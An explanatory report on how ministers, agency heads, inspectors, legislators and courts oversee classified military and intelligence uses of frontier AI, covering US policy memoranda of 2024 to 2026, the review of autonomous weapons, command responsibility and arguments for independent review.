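# Oversight of classified military and intelligence uses of AI by senior officials

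## What is being supervised, and who answers for it

Armed forces and intelligence agencies now run artificial intelligence on their classified computer networks. A small number of senior officials answer for what it does there: ministers, cabinet secretaries, agency heads and top commanders, each responsible for a whole organisation rather than one programme. Much of the recent growth in this use comes from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The same model can translate an intercepted phone call and draft a budget memo, but each use is a separate deployment with its own risks and users.

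Inspectors, auditors, legislators, commissioners and judges also check these deployments, with different powers and at different times. All work under secrecy rules that govern who may know a deployment exists. Most of the public record comes from the United States, and much of that concerns the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

### How secrecy divides knowledge

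The US government classifies information by the harm a leak would do. Leaking confidential information would do "damage" to national security, secret information "serious damage" and top secret information "exceptionally grave damage", according to The War Zone's *Special Access Programs And The Pentagon’s Ecosystem Of Secrecy*. A clearance at one of these levels only makes a person eligible for access. To read a particular file, the person must also have a need to know, which means a job-related reason to see it.

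A special access programme is a classified programme open only to people who hold an ordinary clearance and whom its managers have also approved individually. It is not a classification level above top secret, and one programme can hold material at several levels. Someone already in the programme nominates a newcomer, a central office decides, and the newcomer signs a secrecy agreement and accepts random polygraph tests. Intelligence agencies have a similar system called sensitive compartmented information. According to the Pentagon's own training centre, 75 to 80% of the Pentagon's special access programmes protect the development or purchase of technology, and the rest cover intelligence work and military operations.

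The government acknowledges that some of these programmes exist, such as the one for the B-21 bomber, and keeps only the details secret. It may deny that others exist. For the most sensitive, the secretary of defense can waive the usual reports to Congress, and the law then requires notice only to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee.

The rules that protect a secret programme from spies can also keep senior officials from knowing about it. In the early 1980s a secret military unit called Yellow Fruit provided security and counter-intelligence for missions in Central America. Its director pretended to have retired from the Army and ran the unit through a private consulting firm. An internal audit in 1983 found accounts that did not add up, and courts-martial followed. Nobody had briefed the Army's leaders on the unit, according to a 1989 Army War College publication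 that the War Zone cites, though public documentation of the affair is thin. The Pentagon has since built several tiers of control, from central offices in each service to a committee of under secretaries and vice chiefs who advise the secretary and deputy secretary. On paper, every special access programme now answers to those two officials. But if a programme's staff use an AI tool inside it, an auditor or computer scientist who is not on the access list still cannot examine the tool.

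The Pentagon's networks follow the same divisions. NIPRNet carries unclassified work and connects to the internet, while SIPRNet, for secret material, and JWICS, for top secret material, do not connect to outside networks, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026). Most frontier AI arrives through commercial cloud services, for which the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) grades information by Impact Level. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a security requirements guide, assigns Level 2 to public or barely sensitive data, Level 4 to controlled but unclassified information, Level 5 to unclassified national security systems and Level 6 to classified information up to secret. It does not define Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a "semi-official"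 term for the most highly classified systems.

A commercial cloud service needs two approvals before anyone in the Pentagon can use it for sensitive work. DISA judges whether the service is secure enough to hold information at a given level. An authorising official in the organisation that wants the service then accepts the risk of the particular use. If the Pentagon designates a service for the whole enterprise, one authorisation can cover every component that wants it. Both approvals concern the security of information, not whether a model's answers are accurate or whether a commander should rely on them.

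AI also complicates the classification of information. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom described a hypothetical AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply records, readiness data and deployment plans. It could work out which units will struggle in the next 60 days, a sensitive assessment that no single document contained. Lee's business is selling security products, but the difficulty is evident from the way chatbots combine documents. AI used to manage classification also needs supervision. The Pentagon launched a trial of AI for managing classification and declassification in October 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026).

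### The agreements of 1 May 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic was the only AI company with models available in classified settings, which it supplied through other contractors, according to a Reuters report carried by iTnews. The Pentagon was pressing Anthropic's rivals to follow. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The War Department's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some of these companies build leading models, others mainly supply computing, and Reflection had yet to release a model publicly.

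The release gives the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". This is a form of the "all lawful uses" standard, which lets a government use a supplier's AI for anything the law permits. Anthropic had refused to accept that standard without exceptions. The Pentagon's stated aims were equally broad. It wanted to combine data, improve understanding of a situation and support decisions across warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise operations" (administration).

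A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies already had contracts and others were still settling details. The Pentagon gave neither a start date nor a price. It was also unclear how the department would use the tools, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Two months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren was still asking for the contract terms. In a letter to the secretary of defense, Warren (2026) complained that Congress had received no details beyond the phrase "lawful operational use".

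The models still changed quickly. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that by September about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers, including all the work on Maven, a system that helps staff find and rank targets. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes his view that troops preferred the newer models. They may have, but a supervisor who had spent a year learning where one model goes wrong would have had to start again with another, even though the system was still called Maven.

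### The range of uses

The uses of AI under supervision range from lethal operations to clerical work. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced the agency's first such report in April 2026. Ellis said humans would keep making the important decisions. The agency had also tested 300 AI projects in a year, including translation and data processing, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. Although these were tests rather than deployments, a director would need some time just to read a list of them.

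Surveillance produces more material than people can listen to or read. ITPro's *UK wants an AI-powered anti-hacking system* reports a speech in which the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, said it is putting frontier AI into its operations to translate foreign languages and "find needles in haystacks faster". *How is One of America's Biggest Spy Agencies Using AI?*, which the civil liberties group ACLU wrote when it sued for the US National Security Agency's (NSA) internal studies, says the agency has used various kinds of AI for years, including to monitor its own analysts at work.

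The best-known example of AI for targeting support is Maven, built by Palantir. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) recounts remarks by the Pentagon's chief AI officer that American forces used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day, during the 2026 war in Iran. A senior official would also need to know which of those targets AI proposed, ranked or merely displayed, which is not clear from the total. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports the Pentagon's stated position that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

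Army Cyber Command is building what its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, calls an agent workforce. These agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little prompting, and they help run and defend the Army's networks and attack other networks. Eubank said in October 2026 that humans check the work daily and that the command grants agents more independence as they prove reliable, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). An account of how much humans control can therefore go out of date within months. A joint task force of the NSA and US Cyber Command is also working out how to run commercial models safely on their most secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*.

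Autonomous weapons are harder to count. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that some drones in Ukraine can choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts them off from the operator. The software has to run on board, so it is usually small and specialised, not frontier AI. According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapon" means, so people differ on whether it includes a drone that becomes autonomous only when it loses its signal. If a minister requests a list of such weapons, its length will depend on the definition that staff choose.

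Office work has by far the most users. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). User counts reveal little about what people do on the platform. The May release credited users with "hundreds of thousands of agents", yet in September one official complained to Vincent of being unable to build agents there. Clerical work is not always trivial. Pentagon officials have boasted of using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress, which are one way legislators learn what the department is doing (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

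Some AI tools may be deployed without approval. IBTimes UK, citing a WIRED investigation, reported allegations that a contractor connected a personal AI coding agent to an unclassified Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies used, and left it running for about two months. The contractor's employer, Accenture, says an independent investigation found the allegations to be without merit.

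### Who does what

Six kinds of people and bodies share oversight. Their names and powers vary by country, and the United States and the United Kingdom show the main variations.

| Who | United States | United Kingdom | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior official | Secretary of defense, CIA director | Defence secretary, foreign secretary | Approve, change or stop a deployment |
| Inspector general | Pentagon inspector general | No close equivalent | Audit and investigate from inside, with some legal independence; recommend changes |
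| Auditor | Government Accountability Office | National Audit Office | Examine spending and performance for the legislature |
| Oversight committee | Intelligence and armed services committees | Intelligence and Security Committee | Question officials and receive secret information; in the US, also draft laws and budgets |
| Independent commissioner | No close equivalent | Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Approve or inspect the use of intrusive powers such as interception |
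| Court | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, ordinary federal courts | Investigatory Powers Tribunal, ordinary courts | Decide whether an act was lawful; in some cases authorise it beforehand |

Only the senior official gives orders down the chain of command, the line of authority that runs from the head of government to the person who acts. Other overseers rely on advice, publicity, money or law, and some are more independent than others. The Pentagon's inspector general reports to both Congress and the secretary. The secretary may block an audit that touches on operational plans or intelligence, but must give Congress the reasons. British commissioners are more independent. For the most intrusive warrants, a judge must approve the minister's decision, an arrangement known as the double lock. The double lock applies to the power to collect information, so an agency that adopts a new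 AI model to analyse what it has lawfully collected does not necessarily need a new warrant.

### Answering for what one did not know

In the British system and those modelled on it, a minister answers to parliament for everything the department does, including acts the minister never heard of, which constitutional lawyers call ministerial responsibility. The classic case is Crichel Down, English farmland that the state had taken for bombing practice and that officials later refused to let the former owners buy back. The agriculture minister, Sir Thomas Dugdale, resigned over it in 1954. In the debate that followed, the home secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, said that a minister need not defend an official's conduct if he disapproves of it and did not know of it beforehand, but must still account to parliament for what went wrong. This distinction still holds, so a minister who answers for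 a department must explain what went wrong and put it right, but whether the minister also resigns is a political matter.

The United States has no exact counterpart, because a cabinet secretary does not need the confidence of the legislature to stay in office. A secretary answers first to the president, who can dismiss him or her at will. Congress can summon the secretary to hearings, withhold money and, in extreme cases, impeach. The Army's rule that commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do is a closer parallel. But under the law of war, a commander is criminally responsible for a subordinate's crime only if he or she knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it. Ignorance can therefore be a defence at trial, but the commander must still answer to superiors.

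Making people answer for what they had no way of knowing can be criticised as unfair or merely for show. The usual reply is that the rule gives the person at the top a strong reason to find out, and that without it nobody might answer at all. This reply matters more with AI. A developer supplies the model, another firm supplies the computing, a contractor builds the system around it, an operator acts on its output and a commander approves. The Fudan University essay argues that responsibility can be spread so widely among them that no one holds it. Ministerial responsibility assigns it to one person by rule, but does not by itself ensure that this person knows anything useful.

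### One deployment, from approval to complaint

A hypothetical case shows how the different kinds of oversight fit together. A defence intelligence agency wants a language model to read intercepted messages from a conflict zone and flag people who may be moving weapons. Security staff approve the cloud service. Lawyers confirm that the interception is lawful. The head of the agency signs off on the project, and the defence minister sees one line about it in a list of forty.

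In the third month, the head of the analysis section notices that the model keeps flagging people who repair lorries. She has the engineers change its instructions and forbids her analysts to pass on a name without a second source. This is supervision, which means directing and correcting an activity while it goes on, from inside the organisation that carries it out.

A year later, an inspector general's team examines 200 old flags. In 160 of them, the analyst had approved the name without opening the message behind it. The team reports this and recommends a compulsory check. Its work is review, the examination of an activity by someone outside the line of command, usually afterwards. The inspectors found a problem the section head had missed, but they cannot change the model's instructions, and the head of the agency may reject their recommendation.

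By then border police have turned away a mechanic because of one of the early flags, and he has complained to a tribunal, which rules in his favour. The minister has forgotten the line in the list, but he must explain the error to parliament's intelligence committee, see that the mechanic receives compensation and say what will change. He is accountable, which means he has a duty to explain the decision and bear its consequences whether or not he made it himself.

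The minister was accountable for the whole affair, but it is much less clear whether he supervised any of it. He knew that the project existed and that lawyers had cleared it. He did not know how often the model was wrong, how long analysts spent on each name, or who could switch it off. Warren asked the Pentagon similar questions in July 2026: whether AI plays a part at any stage of target selection, how staff check the accuracy of its output, how they choose a model for a given use, and what tests they use to compare models. A minister who cannot answer such questions about any deployment is supervising in name only, though nobody could remember the answers for every deployment in a defence ministry. Between those extremes, what must an official know about a deployment to be supervising it?

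## The view that the chain of command is enough

People who trust the chain of command would say that a senior official needs to know only who runs a given AI deployment, what rules bind that person, and whether something has gone badly wrong. The Pentagon employs nearly three million people, and no secretary of defense has ever inspected all their maintenance logs or read all their target folders. The secretary sets policy, chooses subordinates, tells them how far they may go without asking, and dismisses or disciplines those who fail. On this view, AI is another tool used by people who already work under these rules.

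The 2003 invasion of Iraq is an example of delegation within limits. American air commanders could approve most strikes themselves, but they needed the agreement of Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, for any strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who ran the air campaign, said afterwards that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all had won approval. The threshold spared Rumsfeld from studying thousands of other targets, which he could not have done. It may also have restrained commanders even though he seems never to have refused a strike, because those who knew where the threshold lay may have dropped or redesigned their worst proposals before he saw them.

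The law of war governs what people do, whatever tool they use, so a deliberate attack on civilians is as unlawful when software proposed the target as when a sergeant did. There is also a democratic argument. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* describes a chain that runs from the American people through the president they elect to the soldier. Voters can remove the president and the president can remove the secretary, but neither voters nor soldiers choose the staff of an AI company or an inspector's office. A single line of authority also makes it harder to shift blame, because if a commander, an ethics board and an outside reviewer have all approved a system, each can blame the other two.

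The Pentagon's new software rules, in force since 8 September 2026, apply this view to everyday work. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers remain fully accountable for code that AI writes for them. They must treat such code as unverified, put it through the same or similar checks as code written by hand, and have a person approve any change that affects security or safety. They must also record which models and versions they used.

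Later that month Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, signed an order on defences against drones that relies on management by exception, in which a superior hears only about cases that have not gone to plan. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that each step in the approval process now has an owner, a deadline and a route for escalation. If an approving office does not reply within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's front office. This takes up very little of his time, but it alerts him only to delays. He would have to learn by another route if a system won quick approval and then performed badly.

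### The memorandum of June 2026

President Trump made this view policy on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. The memorandum attributes public trust in the military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability". Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

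Under adoption, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". Under adaptation, they should buy commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and customise it or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. Under assurance, they must test systems, ensure they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and prevent any supplier from disabling or altering a system without the government's approval. Under accountability, they may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and commanders, directors and heads of agencies "shall remain responsible and accountable" for enforcing these prohibitions.

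The word "remain" confirms a responsibility that these people already had, and the clause gives them no new means of meeting it. Its scope is also limited, because the obligations in the accountability pillar concern free speech, bias, surveillance, privacy and constitutional rights. A commander answers for the accuracy of a targeting system under other rules, such as the law of war and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

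The memorandum comes closer to describing supervision when it defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it as needed. But it makes controllability a requirement for AI systems, and does not specify who should monitor them or how often.

Trump left much of the detail to documents due by 3 September 2026. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for the government's most sensitive computers, was to work with the White House budget director to write an AI governance policy that included reporting requirements. A classified annex was due on the same day. Agency heads must bring their own rules into line with all this and review them every year. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also had until early October to propose standard methods of testing AI. For anyone who believes in delegation, the reporting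 requirements are probably the most important item, since they determine what an agency head hears about, but the memorandum does not specify them.

A much more specific duty requires agencies to end their contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head may set up a process for granting exceptions of up to a year where national security requires the relationship. Agency heads must report every exception to two White House advisers within 30 days, in writing and "without designee", so they cannot hand the task to a deputy. The exceptions do not excuse an agency from testing or any other safeguard. They are the only matter on which the public text forbids agency heads to delegate. The White House therefore knew how to require a senior official's personal attention, but did so for the choice of supplier and not for what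 the AI does.

### What the earlier memorandum required

NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden signed in October 2024. In its fact sheet, the White House calls NSM-25 outdated and says it imposed "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers.

NSM-25 set up a layer of management between the agency head and the people using AI. The memorandum, reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), required each agency to have a chief AI officer and a governance board of senior leaders. A companion framework was to list uses too dangerous to allow and identify "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to security, safety or rights. For high-impact uses, agencies had to weigh benefits against risks, check data quality, test the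 system, reduce unlawful bias, train and oversee users, and keep monitoring the system. Agencies could waive these practices through a process NSM-25 required them to create.

Each agency also had to keep an annual inventory of its high-impact uses and update the agency head and the president's national security adviser on it. Privacy and civil liberties officials were to report their findings to agency heads, who had to "monitor, assess, and mitigate risks" from their agency's AI. Together these provisions gave senior officials something close to a duty to know about these uses, but could not ensure that they read the inventory.

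| | NSM-25 (October 2024) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Management of AI inside an agency | Chief AI officer and governance board | For the governance policy to settle |
| Forbidden uses | A list in a companion framework | Censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance |
| Riskier uses | Minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses, with waivers | Testing for all systems, with no separate class in the public text |
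| Information for the agency head | Annual inventory; findings of privacy and civil liberties officials | For the governance policy to settle |
| Information for the White House | The inventory; annual progress reports for at least five years | Written notice of each supplier waiver |

The contrast is smaller than the table suggests. NSM-25 also relied on the chain of command, and the chief AI officers, boards and privacy officials all worked for the agencies they oversaw. Trump's governance policy should also follow the budget office's rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. Those 2025 rules still require chief AI officers, governance boards, inventories and minimum safeguards for high-impact uses, so much of the old oversight structure may return under a new name. Privacy campaigners expect less. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing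 Guardrails on AI* (2026) says NSPM-11 only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

### The January strategy memo

Hegseth had already told the Pentagon to move faster. In his *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memo of 9 January 2026, he ordered staff to make suppliers' newest models available within 30 days of their public release and to write "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts within 180 days. He launched seven "pace-setting projects", from drone swarms to office agents. Each has a single accountable leader, who must show progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. He also allowed internal requirements that slow deployment to be waived, unless a statute imposes them.

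Hegseth's system is a very clear example of this view. A named person owns each project, superiors see the results monthly, and the secretary can remove anyone who fails. Advocates of outside review often ask for less frequent contact than that. The problem is that Hegseth chose to measure speed. He wrote that the Pentagon must accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. A project leader who hears this will reasonably put speed first, and may have few errors to report at the monthly meeting because nobody looked for them.

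### Senior review of autonomous weapons

Senior officials give autonomous weapons closer attention than most military AI. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they are fielded for operational use.

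The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior American officer, sit on both panels. The third member is the under secretary for research and engineering in the review before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the review before fielding. All three members of a panel must agree. The secretary of defense takes no part, so even this review relies on delegation.

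Before development, the officials must verify that commanders and operators will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must also keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or ask for instructions. The officials also check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, that there is a plan for realistic tests, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

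Before a weapon is fielded, the officials look for evidence that the plans worked. Testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators need training, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail. An approved weapon must go through both stages of review again if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets take it outside the earlier approval.

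The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no single level of judgment that fits every context. The directive does not require a person to control the weapon manually or approve each shot. A commander who understands the weapon and decides when, where and why to launch it may have exercised enough judgment.

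Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected;
- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attack, if an operator supervises them and they aim only at equipment;
- similar weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

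The directive does not cover cyber tools, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

These boundaries leave most of the AI that a defence secretary answers for outside the review. A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if AI finds possible targets, points them out to an operator and ranks the ones selected, as long as the operator decides which to engage. If people chose the targets that Maven helped to strike in Iran, as the Pentagon maintains, the senior review would not have applied. It would not apply to the Army's cyber agents either. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should extend the working definition to software that selects targets and directs force, because lethal decisions increasingly take place there. CSIS, a Washington think tank, takes this position even though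 it wants the United States to adopt autonomous warfare faster.

It is also hard to tell how much effect the senior review has had. In 2022, ten years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon official confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it. The process may also have discouraged proposals, since Lawfare describes confusion inside the Pentagon over the scope of the review, which some leaders saw as a bureaucratic obstacle. After the 2023 update, officials repeatedly refused to discuss which weapons had gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The public therefore cannot compare approvals with refusals, or check whether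 the three officials ever sent a design back.

NSPM-11 ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. In late July, while the update was still pending, Tan favoured tighter definitions over a complete rewrite. By early December there was no public report of a new version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new version without publicity. The law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, so some members of Congress may know more.

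Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried about what a hurried revision might remove, and asked Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment. This should also concern people who think the chain of command is enough, because a commander can hardly answer for a weapon if subordinates have not had time to learn how it behaves.

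A Pentagon memo of 30 November 2026 set out the next steps towards an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters by October 2027. The project's two leaders, who report directly to Hegseth, wrote that if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A single commander would give the secretary one person to hold to account for drone warfare. But that commander would presumably also want the drones in service quickly, and would be the secretary's main source of information about them.

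### A sympathetic critic

Michael Horowitz is well placed to judge the position because he used to direct the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, whose director receives requests for senior review under the 2023 directive. In 2022, as an official, he also confirmed that nobody had yet triggered the full process. The Council on Foreign Relations published his assessment of NSPM-11 alongside one by Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*).

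Horowitz sees more continuity than change. Experts from both parties have argued for years that humans in the chain of command must remain responsible for military AI, and he thinks the memorandum's language on this would be a meaningful step if the administration took it seriously. He also thinks updating Directive 3000.09 is sensible, given how quickly the technology changes, though he reserves judgment on the update's content.

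Horowitz accepts nearly everything the chain-of-command view recommends, but he does not believe the chain is enough by itself because he doubts the administration's credibility. He writes that the White House has spent 18 months showing that it believes executive power has no constraints, so a memorandum about accountability and the rule of law reads differently than it would have under another president. He thinks human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances, so he wants Congress to keep watching.

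Nguyen reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. He approves of holding commanders and agency heads accountable, since they already have the authority, and of moving AI testing into the government. But he argues that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it, and that the executive should not decide alone what counts as unlawful surveillance. He wants Congress to write the memorandum's main elements into law.

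### Responsibility without knowledge

The main objection to the chain-of-command view is that it makes officials responsible without ensuring that they are informed. The legal doctrine of command responsibility shows how difficult this is to correct afterwards. It applies only to superiors who had effective control over the perpetrator, and much of the debate has been about how much notice of the crime they must have had.

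An early case set a very low standard for holding commanders responsible. In 1945 an American military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines. Prosecutors had not proved that he ordered them, and American attacks had badly damaged his communications. Many lawyers have since regarded the verdict as punishing him for holding his post.

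Later judges required more before holding a commander responsible. Tihomir Blaškić commanded Bosnian Croat forces during the war in Bosnia, and the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried him for crimes that included acts by his troops. The tribunal's statute applied to a superior who "knew or had reason to know" of a crime. The trial judges read this as "should have known", so a commander who had negligently failed to find out could be guilty. As Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) explain in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, the appeal judges rejected this negligence standard in 2004 and required that information putting the commander on notice of offences had actually been available to him. They also held that awareness of some risk, "however low", was not enough.

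The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, has a broader rule for military commanders, which covers those who knew of the crimes or, in the circumstances at the time, "should have known". The test for civilian superiors is narrower. Prosecutors must show that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. A defence minister is a civilian, though one who directs operations might count as effectively acting as a commander. The United States has not joined the court.

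Suppose a minister approves a targeting system after a briefing that it sometimes mistakes farm vehicles for rocket launchers. Months later it makes that mistake, and a family dies. The minister knew such an error was possible, but under the reasoning in Blaškić, that general awareness would not make him criminally responsible. Command responsibility also requires a crime by a subordinate. Software cannot form criminal intent, and an operator who trusted it in good faith may not have committed a crime either. Malik and colleagues add that a system acting at machine speed may give its commander no warning before the harm occurs. They conclude that the doctrine deepens the accountability problem. Criminal law will seldom hold the most senior officials responsible for errors by AI.

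This need not trouble believers in the chain of command too much, because most accountability has never depended on criminal courts. A president can dismiss a secretary for failing to ask an obvious question. Congress can also impose a duty to know. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose leaders pleaded ignorance of its accounting, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires chief executives of listed companies to certify personally that they have reviewed the financial reports and are responsible for the controls that bring them the facts. Knowingly signing a false certificate is a crime. Chief executives still don't check every invoice, but they can no longer plead ignorance of the whole system.

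Military AI already has partial equivalents. Officials who approve an autonomous weapon must verify specific facts about it, and under NSM-25, agency heads received a yearly inventory. A president could go further and require the secretary to certify personally, rather than through a designee, which high-impact uses are running, what tests they passed and what errors have been found since. That would answer much of the objection if the secretary had time to understand the certificate and staff were willing to report bad news. Neither is certain, and auditors have already had reason to examine the Pentagon's responsible-AI office.

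The comparison with company law also exposes a weakness in certification under a presidential memorandum. Sarbanes-Oxley works partly because people outside the company can catch a false certificate. Auditors examine the accounts, regulators can investigate and shareholders can sue. A secretary who certified a secret AI programme under a memorandum would owe the duty to certify to the president, who could waive it, ignore a breach or abolish it. The inventory that NSM-25 required for agency heads lost its legal basis in June 2026, less than 20 months after Biden created it.

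## The view that independent reviewers are needed

Very few people outside the chain of command could catch a false certificate about a secret programme. Ashley Deeks starts from this problem in *The Double Black Box* (2025), the fullest case for independent review of national security AI. Deeks is a law professor at the University of Virginia who spent ten years as a State Department lawyer and was later deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council. She accepts that governments need secrets and that their armed forces and spies will use AI. But she argues that putting hard-to-explain software inside closed institutions weakens the existing checks on them, so more kinds of people need to oversee them.

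### The two boxes

The outer box is official secrecy. In an earlier article, *Secrecy Surrogates* (Deeks, 2020), she describes how governments misuse it to conceal bad policies, incompetence and broken laws, and to avoid defending their decisions. Secrecy can also do harm when officials act in good faith, because a small group may miss for years a mistake that an outsider would spot at once. Most officials see only part of the classified information because of the need-to-know rule, though a few "super users" can see any of it.

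The inner box is the model, a neural network that turns inputs into outputs through a huge number of numerical settings. No single setting explains an answer. Engineers can measure how often the model is right, but they usually cannot say why it picked one house over the one next door. A user can ask the model to explain its answer, but the explanation may be plausible and wrong. In Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja's *The Double Black Box* (2025), a podcast about the book, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein objected that people also invent reasons for what they do. Deeks replied that Congress can call in a cabinet secretary and keep asking questions until the answers make sense, which may be harder with software.

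Secrecy and the opacity of AI models each weaken the remedies for the other. The usual remedy for secrecy is to let in a few trusted outsiders, such as judges or members of an oversight committee, and have officials explain themselves to them. But if the officials do not know why a model flagged a name, even an outsider with full access will learn only that it did. The usual remedy for an opaque model is to let many people try it, so that researchers can probe it, customers can complain and journalists can compare its mistakes. Secrecy keeps nearly all of these people away. It also helps less if someone leaks the secret because, as Deeks pointed out in a University of Virginia School of Law webinar, any newspaper reader can understand a leaked memo, but not a leaked algorithm.

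### Lawfulness, effectiveness, accountability and justification

Deeks judges oversight by whether it makes the government act lawfully and effectively, answer for its errors and justify its decisions. She calls these public law values. She chose them partly because people who disagree about whether to build a weapon may still agree that whoever builds it should obey the law. Most of the failures she describes predate modern AI, and she argues that AI would make similar ones more likely or harder to detect.

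Her example for lawfulness comes from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which authorises surveillance in secret. According to the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from the book, the office of the director of national intelligence misunderstood how the NSA's surveillance tools worked and so misdescribed them to the court. Engineers had designed those tools and could have explained them. But a government lawyer may be unable to find out even what data a contractor's neural network was trained on, or whether collecting that data required a warrant.

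The example for effectiveness is the Gulf of Tonkin incident. In August 1964 the White House told Congress that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers. The attack had not happened, but Congress gave President Johnson very broad authority to use force in Vietnam. Deeks thinks it would probably have given him less authority if more officials and legislators had known the truth. A model's false detection could mislead people in the same way, and legislators might not know that a model had contributed to the report they were reading.

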